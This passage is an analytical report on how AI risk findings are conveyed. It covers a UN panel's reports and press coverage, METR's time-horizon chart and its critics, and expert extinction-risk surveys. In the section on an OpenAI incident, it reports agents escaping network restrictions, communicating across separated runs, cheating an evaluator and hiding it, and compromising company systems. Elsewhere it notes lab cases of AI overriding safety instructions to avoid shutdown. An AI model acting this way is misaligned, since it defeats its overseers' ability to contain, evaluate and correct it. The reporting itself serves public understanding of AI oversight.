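In the panel's announcement of the report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either on its own or through malicious users. Reuters quoted him in full. The Jerusalem Post republished the Reuters story under an accurate headline about AI outpacing scientific understanding and government policy, but the page's title, which browsers display on the tab, was *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. The title wrongly described science as what AI could harm, when Bengio had said that science could not guarantee the absence of harm.

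This was probably a slip in shortening the story, and few readers would have taken it seriously once they opened the page. A subtler problem is that readers may misread the quotation itself. Scientists cannot guarantee that an aircraft will not crash either, but aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Nobody can show a comparable limit on the risk from AI. "Cannot guarantee" could describe either situation, and a reader who thinks of aircraft will find it much less worrying than Bengio intended.

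Reuters also reported possible developments as predictions. The panel had listed self-improving agents and AI "deeply embedded as an economic actor" as long-term developments under a heading that began with the word "Possible". Reuters wrote that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI embedded more deeply in the economy, omitting the heading's qualifier, as happened with the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table. It also said that the complexity of AI's tasks is doubling every four to seven months, but the panel had attributed this finding to one study of certain software tasks.

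Other outlets conveyed the panel's uncertainty better. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, quoted the panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It also reported that AI systems had overridden safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and specified that this happened in laboratory settings.

The strongest claim of certainty came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who said at the launch, "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Ressa repeated the second sentence with approval.

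The UN panel was confident that AI capabilities were improving quickly, that a few companies and countries controlled the most advanced systems, and that methods for testing and overseeing these systems were lagging behind. But it said it did not know the answers to several questions that finance and labour ministers would ask first, including whether gains in particular tasks would add up to growth across an economy and how AI would affect jobs. It reported that the employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

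Ressa told reporters that the report was honest about what the panel did not know. She said such admissions tend to disappear because careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose out to loud ones.

Guterres told governments "do not wait". He was entitled to give political advice, but the panel's summary of the evidence dilemma makes this advice seem to follow more directly from the science than it does. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early could also go wrong, but the UN panel's executive summary mentions only that the evidence might arrive too late.

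### What the OpenAI incident showed and what might follow

In September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the agents' individual steps.

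The panel's page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, cites as evidence disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR, and wider research. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It adds that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

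In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel says it separates what the incident shows from possible future developments. It does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. This is the clearest statement about uncertainty in any of the five documents because it rules out the usual misreadings, that the incident proves disaster is coming or that the lack of an estimate means the risk is small.

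The UN panel's September definition of loss of control is broader than the one in the February International AI Safety Report. The February report used the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The panel uses it when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents did not meet the February definition, since people stopped them, but they came much closer to the September one because the restrictions around them did not hold for some weeks. A reader comparing the two documents could therefore think the experts had changed their estimate of the risk, when they had partly changed the definition.

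The press release was somewhat less careful. One sentence "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The next begins "In simple terms" and presents that open question as a finding, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

News outlets chose the simple version. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) applied "unraveling" only to safeguards for AI agents and also reported the open question. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) applied the word to AI safety as a whole, which would include problems unrelated to the incident, such as bias and false information.

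Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the panel's choice of subject as well as its wording. They attribute the incident to OpenAI's failure to secure and oversee its tests, and argue that the panel shifted the blame from the company to the model by writing about what the agents wanted or risked. They also criticised the brief for noting that some experts find human extinction plausible and others find it highly unlikely, then stating that no reliable estimate is available. In their view, this supposedly neutral position still serves to justify concern, when the company's legal liability would already be reason enough to act.

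The panel anticipated part of this criticism. It said in the press release that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. In the brief, it noted that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' choices about training and access. Tucker and colleagues respond that the panel does not stick to this, since it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group.

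Their argument about liability works well for damage that has already happened, because a court can decide who pays for a break-in without estimating the chance of extinction. It works less well for the future losses the panel had in mind, which could be too large for any single firm to cover.

The sentence about the two groups of experts is also weak because the groups may not disagree. An event can be both plausible and highly unlikely. A 5% chance of human extinction would fit both descriptions, and it would be terrifying. The panel would have told readers more by asking both groups for a range of probabilities.

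### Speed, independence and firmness

Ressa told reporters that the panel's members had written the July report in about a month and a half, and Guterres praised them for delivering in record time. The text shows a few signs of haste. The executive summary states that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim is only about the United States. A minister elsewhere would need to know that the figure comes from one country, and an outside reviewer would probably have noticed the mismatch.

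The panel defends the report as preliminary and says a slower one would have been out of date. Ressa said its numbers ran through May and already felt old by July. The panel has promised updates, and its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. These points reasonably answer complaints about missing topics, but they are a weaker answer to errors in the executive summary, because most governments will read that part and readers rarely return to check a corrected version.

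A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's value comes from its independence. They thought the report did not settle how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates that independence.

The panel included a statement on its independence. As UN experts on mission, its members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, although the UN employs them. The panel also names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors.

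The promise about instructions doesn't cover every source of bias. A scientist whose employer sells AI, or whose research depends on a company's money, may favour that company without being told to. The July report lists members by name and country but not employer, and doesn't give the amounts of the donations. It lists Bengio only under "Canada", while the February report also gives his affiliations, which include LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. None of this shows that an outside interest shaped the text, but the critics argue that readers shouldn't have to trust that none did. The panel could largely meet this criticism by printing each member's employer and funding beside their name.

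The human rights group Manushya Foundation called the July report a "citation collage" with 386 references and no conclusion, and blamed a mandate to assess risk without any authority. Journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs on why they made no recommendations, and one from AFP said that decades of description by the IPCC had not been enough. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, and that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy.

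That answers the complaint about recommendations, but the panel could state its findings more firmly without recommending anything. The IPCC is not allowed to tell governments what to do either, and it still commits to judgments such as "very likely". The panel also does not always follow its rule against recommendations. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a ban on all use of generative AI by minors would conflict with beneficial uses. Both are policy judgments, and the panel states them more firmly than its findings on jobs.

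### The case for and against a fixed scale

Scientists in such a young field might reasonably not want a fixed scale. The IPCC, founded in 1988, did not adopt its likelihood terms until 2001. Even then, it used them too early for the rapid loss of Antarctic ice, which made a guess look like a measurement, and it later conceded that it could not assess the likelihood. AI experts would face the same temptation with events that have never happened, because they have no past cases to count.

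A single range can also hide disagreement among the experts, which was Smithson's objection to the IPCC's ranges. Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, and an official probability would probably stay in speeches and briefings long after the experts had changed their minds. Agreeing on a scale would also take time, which the UN panel did not have.

These objections are stronger against likelihood terms for rare disasters than against a confidence scale like the IPCC's, which requires no probabilities. The UN panel has already given a rough indication of its confidence by listing seven areas where it can't draw firm conclusions. It could have put the same information next to each claim in its executive summary.

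The reports use probability words without a scale that defines them. Bengio and colleagues write "likely" and leave each reader to supply a number, and experiments on the IPCC's terms show that those numbers vary widely. Britain's NCSC has used defined terms for AI threats since 2024, so defining them is possible even in a young field, although its experience also shows that defined terms don't make a vague forecast precise.

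It would probably be most practical to start with confidence ratings and add a likelihood only where the experts can name a specific outcome and a date. The case for this is stronger because both bodies intend to publish regularly. If the panel had rated its confidence in the finding on biological weapons in July 2026, a government reading the May 2027 report could tell whether the evidence had changed or only the wording.

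## METR's time-horizon chart and how it was misread

The UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. That finding goes back to a chart METR first published in March 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical critique, credits the chart with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially and with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

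### From a timed task to a point on the chart

METR rates an AI model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking a certain kind of file from a list of names, takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours. Software scores every attempt.

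Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives slow ones less weight than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in 2, 3 and 9 hours, the human time is 3.8 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.7. The researchers had to estimate the human time themselves for 21 tasks.

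Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For every model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve to the model's results gives β and h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

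The chart plots these horizons against the models' release dates. The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% and at 80%

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80% success rate the horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The two figures are points on the same curve, and together they determine the rest of it. With natural logarithms, β comes to about 0.58, and the formula gives these success rates:

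| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

The last row is extrapolated from the curve because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours.

An official who hears "nearly five hours" will imagine handing over half a day's work, while one who hears "27 minutes" will imagine a tool that needs checking after every small job and is no better in this respect than older models. Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. A tax office that cannot easily spot mistakes needs a success rate far above 80%. For a security agency, the 50% figure is more relevant, because a criminal can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again.

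Retrying helps less than one might expect from a 50% success rate, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, explains that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, five attempts would solve about 66% of the tasks, compared with 97% if every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss.

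The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short ones.

METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes has a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is easy to forget when the estimate is given to the minute. The upper end is more than 11 times the lower, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the original doubling rate. According to The Decoder, METR thought the upper end was probably noise from having too few long tasks.

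### What METR corrected

In January 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, on the limits of the method. Kwa stood by the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

His first correction was that the vertical axis shows how much human labour the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long it can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. If an agent works five times as fast as people do, it finishes a five-hour job in one hour. A regulator who mistook the horizon for running time and required a human check after four hours would be three hours too late.

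Kwa's note and the page with the chart correct several other misreadings.

| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| A model can take over any task shorter than its horizon | Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating |
| The horizon holds for all intellectual work | The tasks are mostly software and research; horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter |
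| A five-hour task is five hours of an experienced employee's work | It is closer to five hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project |
| A model 10% above the last one is better | The error is about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models |
| Twice the horizon means twice the automation | The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix |
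| A thousand one-hour problems make a thousand-hour task | They are a one-hour task done a thousand times |

The third misreading can change the figure a lot. On METR's own software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor five hours could take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. A minister asking how much of a department's programming AI could do would want the maintainers' times.

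### The path of the doubling claim

The UN panel credited its range to one study, but the range matches two METR estimates. The paper's estimate is a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023.

The range "four to seven months" combines a slower average rate over the whole period with a faster recent one, but a reader will probably take it as the margin of error around a single rate. The difference matters for planning because, over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

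The news versions lost more.

| Version | Wording | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) | AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months | Task length, human time, success rate |
| Reuters on the UN report, July 2026 | The complexity of AI's tasks is doubling every four to seven months | The single study, software, human time, success rate |
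| Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, headline | As in the title | Software, success rate |

Coast FM said earlier in its story that the graph covers software development, but "twice as good" greatly overstates the effect of a doubled horizon. If Opus 4.5's horizon doubled and its success curve kept the same steepness, its success rate on a one-hour task would rise from 71% to 79%.

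Reuters' "complexity" is an understandable slip, since METR itself describes the horizon on its page as a measure of a task's difficulty. But how long a task takes a human is not the same as how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian used the successes and failures of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for them. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

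The International AI Safety Report 2026 avoided most of these problems by leaving the doubling out of its headline claim. Its executive summary states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This wording makes clear that the time is a person's and that the claim covers only some programming tasks. The half hour is close to Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so the report evidently used that measure. "Reliably" is generous for an 80% success rate, and adding "four times out of five" would have been just as easy to read.

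### Critics and replies

Most criticism of METR's method concerns either the human times or the choice of tasks. On human times, Nguyen and Fithian point out that 29% of the tasks in the larger suite have no usable times from human attempts, compared with about 12% in the original paper. For those tasks, METR used an expert's estimate. Kwa had already responded to this kind of objection, arguing that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times barely affect the slope. But he also passed on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks lack human times, and that a consistent error in the times assigned to them could distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

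In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the chart under different assumptions to test the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons of individual models were less stable. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make their times too short and could make the doubling time itself wrong.

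Critics of the choice of tasks worry that it gives companies an incentive to train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six tasks that take two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR's January suite partly addressed this by adding tasks, which raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

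*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raised a deeper objection, which adding tasks does not address. Software can score all the tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. Kwa largely conceded this. Companies can train on anything that a computer can grade, so METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do to avoid overstating what models do in practice. Kwa and colleagues had also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, though performance on messier and less messy tasks improved at a similar rate.

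Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His latest extrapolation, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

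Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks, rather than from a METR measurement. Some of the gap may therefore come from the conversion. METR had also never presented its horizons as applying to ordinary office work. Naam's comparison is better evidence against forecasters who extend the chart to whole jobs than against the chart, though the comparison does give officials a reason to ask for figures from real workplaces.

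Nguyen and Fithian object to METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They fitted a more flexible curve, which better predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting. Kwa had already recommended something similar to anyone with enough tasks, and explained that METR wanted a method people could easily understand. The new estimates differ most from METR's for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

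A government can rely on the chart for the rough pace of progress on well-defined software tasks, but should not use it to compare individual models. Even the pace depends on the years measured. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The writer expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

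### The chart in late 2026

By early 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left too few unsolved tasks to measure how much better the next model is.

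On 8 May 2026, METR added the last point to that version of the chart, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On the chart's page, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A reader who saw no new points that summer could easily have concluded that progress had stalled.

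It is also less clear what the axis means for longer tasks. Cotra pointed out that one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. A project of that length may be a bundle of shorter tasks, just as a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred half-minute tasks. In that case, a model that can consistently do two weeks' work might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. One of her colleagues proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

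On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal, citing The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate is faster than the range the UN panel gave in July.

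In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach one-month tasks, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A time horizon of 40 hours in autumn 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach that length around the middle of 2027. This assumes that the pace continues and that the old and new task suites measure the same thing.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two results from METR's new open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results bear directly on whether AI can take over AI research, which depends on choosing good questions as well as writing code. They cannot be inferred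 from the time-horizon curve, so a policymaker who sees only the chart will miss them.

The longer tasks let METR measure horizons that the old suite could not, but its latest judgments of the best models rest on little testing. In September METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release. In November METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic, which makes both models.

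## Expert surveys of AI risk and the single number

Nobody can test for human extinction the way METR tests whether a model can complete a task, and there are no past cases to count. Assessors could take the rule that gave the odds for the two coins and apply it to humanity's long record of survival. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that a naive calculation of this kind gives at most about a 1% chance of extinction in the next century. But the calculation assumes the next century will be like earlier ones, which had no advanced AI. Assessors therefore ask specialists for their judgment, as the IPCC does for the burning embers.

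Researchers can ask experts about AI risk in several ways. In a survey, people answer once, without seeing anyone else's answers. In a Delphi study, they see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds, as in the elicitation behind the IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams. This can clear up disagreements caused by a misread definition, so those that remain are more likely to be real. Members of a forecasting panel regularly answer new questions, mostly about events with a date and a checkable outcome, so the organisers can later score their forecasts.

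### What 2,778 researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of AI researchers at the time it came out. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation was vague about the topic to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on risk. The researchers' checks found no large bias, but nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered.

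Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

| What probability do you put on... | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

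Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely through loss of control than through AI in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high, perhaps because the question described a mechanism they could picture.

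Wording mattered even more for dates. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower after the graduates saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but Grace and colleagues accept that such gaps make the combined answers an unreliable guide to the truth, while defending the answers as one piece of evidence among several.

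### How the 5% travelled

The 5% figure predates the 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked a broader question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It told respondents to assume that machines able to outdo humans at every task will exist, and asked how likely it was that their long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5% each time. *ARCHES* quoted the 2016 result in 2020. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) included the 2022 result in a table of risk assessments and attributed it to 738 AI experts, although only 559 had answered that question.

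Both papers kept the survey's wording, but neither could show changes in opinion that the median didn't reflect. Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the broader question stayed the same, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in 2025, gave 2061 as the survey's median date for AI exceeding human performance, but that was the 2016 result, and the latest was 2047. It also reported that 10% of experts "answered 2026", apparently misreading a 10% probability as 10% of respondents.

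Two estimates can be the same number but measure different risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026. That figure covers every cause, and AI accounts for only about 3 percentage points of it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* handles the survey better. It gives the exact question, the median, the mean and the number of respondents, and compares the results with the Harvard audience's median of 50%. It also explains that the two differ so much because the audience chose to attend, its question added the word "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed.

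### Ten invented answers

The gap between the survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2% gives some indication of how the answers were spread. The two panels below each have ten invented members.

| Panel | Answers (%) | Median | Mean | Answers of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 9, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 5% | 16.2% | 4 |
| United | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

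The median of ten ranked answers is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. In the divided panel those are 1% and 9%, so the median is 5%, although nobody gave an answer between the two. If the person who answered 9% changed to 1%, the median would fall to 1%, while the mean would fall only to 15.4%.

The divided panel has the same median and mean as the survey's first question, and a similar share of answers at 10% or more. The survey results rule out anything like the united panel, but they don't prove that the researchers formed two camps, because a smooth spread with a few very high answers could give the same results. Public figures are even further apart. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero.

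### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to compare many AI risks instead of giving one figure for all of them. The Delphi study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

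For each risk, the raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers and read each other's anonymous comments.

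The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes new measures.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chosen as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | Outside the top five |
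| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Outside the top five |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, and held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for acting.

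"Catastrophe" here covers events as different as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion and a global loss of privacy. An expert on weapons may have been thinking of deaths, while an expert on unemployment may have been thinking of money. A headline that gave 18 risks a "10% or more" chance of catastrophe, with deaths as the only example, would mislead readers about most of them.

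The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into a single figure. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If one chain of events caused them all, that chance would still be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and warn against inferring one, because the risks are probably linked.

### Severity and "top concern"

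The experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these top concerns but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that different people answered the two questions. Everyone saw all 24 risks when choosing top concerns, but only people with relevant knowledge rated a risk's severity. Someone who works on privacy might pick overreliance because it is often in the news, or because the severity scale did not suit the harm it does.

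The severity ratings are more useful to a government deciding what to prepare for, because the raters knew the subject. But specialists may be unusually worried about their own field, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The order within the top five also means very little, because those averages differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale.

### What the charts show of the spread

The study's main chart has a ridge for each risk, showing how the experts on average divided their points among the five levels. These averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. The average is 20% whether three experts each put 20% on catastrophe or one puts 60% and the others put nothing. The blurred colours of the burning embers have the same ambiguity. Saeri and colleagues write in their limitations section that the experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe.

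The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9–26.4%, shows how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. With ten times as many raters, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width, even if they disagreed just as much.

In the coloured grid of industry sectors, a stronger shade means a higher median rating of vulnerability. A medium shade could mean that everyone answered "moderately vulnerable" or that the panel split. The published results suggest that splits were common. When the experts rated who was vulnerable, they reached the study's standard for consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The dots that mark consensus in the sector grid appear only in the supplement.

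The chart of top concerns runs from yellow to red, and the reddest bar is weapons and cyberattacks, though nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it. With three choices each among 24 risks, the average risk could be chosen by at most 12.5% of experts, so they chose weapons and cyberattacks about twice as often as the average risk.

### Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

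In the Forecasting Research Institute forecasts that Bengio and colleagues used, experts saw a 50% chance of AI solving problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, with 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% accuracy by 2030. They also expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

Two groups of forecasters estimated whether AI could speed up its own development. AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that, in the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments, gave 8%. When both numbers are printed, a minister can see that the groups disagree, but not how far people within each group differed, or why.

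The box of key information that opens the chapter includes none of these figures and notes that there is little expert consensus on the most likely path. The four scenarios for 2030 have no probabilities.

The same forecast can also sound different depending on who describes it. Bengio and colleagues write that experts expect the use of self-driving vehicles to "still be limited in 2030". *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's account of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, describes dramatic growth, from 0.27% of US rideshare trips in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030. Both descriptions apparently rest on the same panel. Either adjective fits a forecast of more than seventyfold growth that still leaves human drivers with four trips in five, so the number is more useful than either one.

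The panel began in June 2025 and has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" AI progress in 2030 as the scenario that best matched reality. In that scenario, AI outdoes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

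The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to choose a scenario can differ a lot from the probability they give that scenario. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress might expect 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. They should then answer 21.5%, more than twice their probability of rapid progress. After a reader pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the text, but an automatically generated summary below the announcement still contained "a 23% chance".

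Disputes over the institute's summaries have continued. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm that promotes superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post about a February survey left out nuance that was in the full report.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

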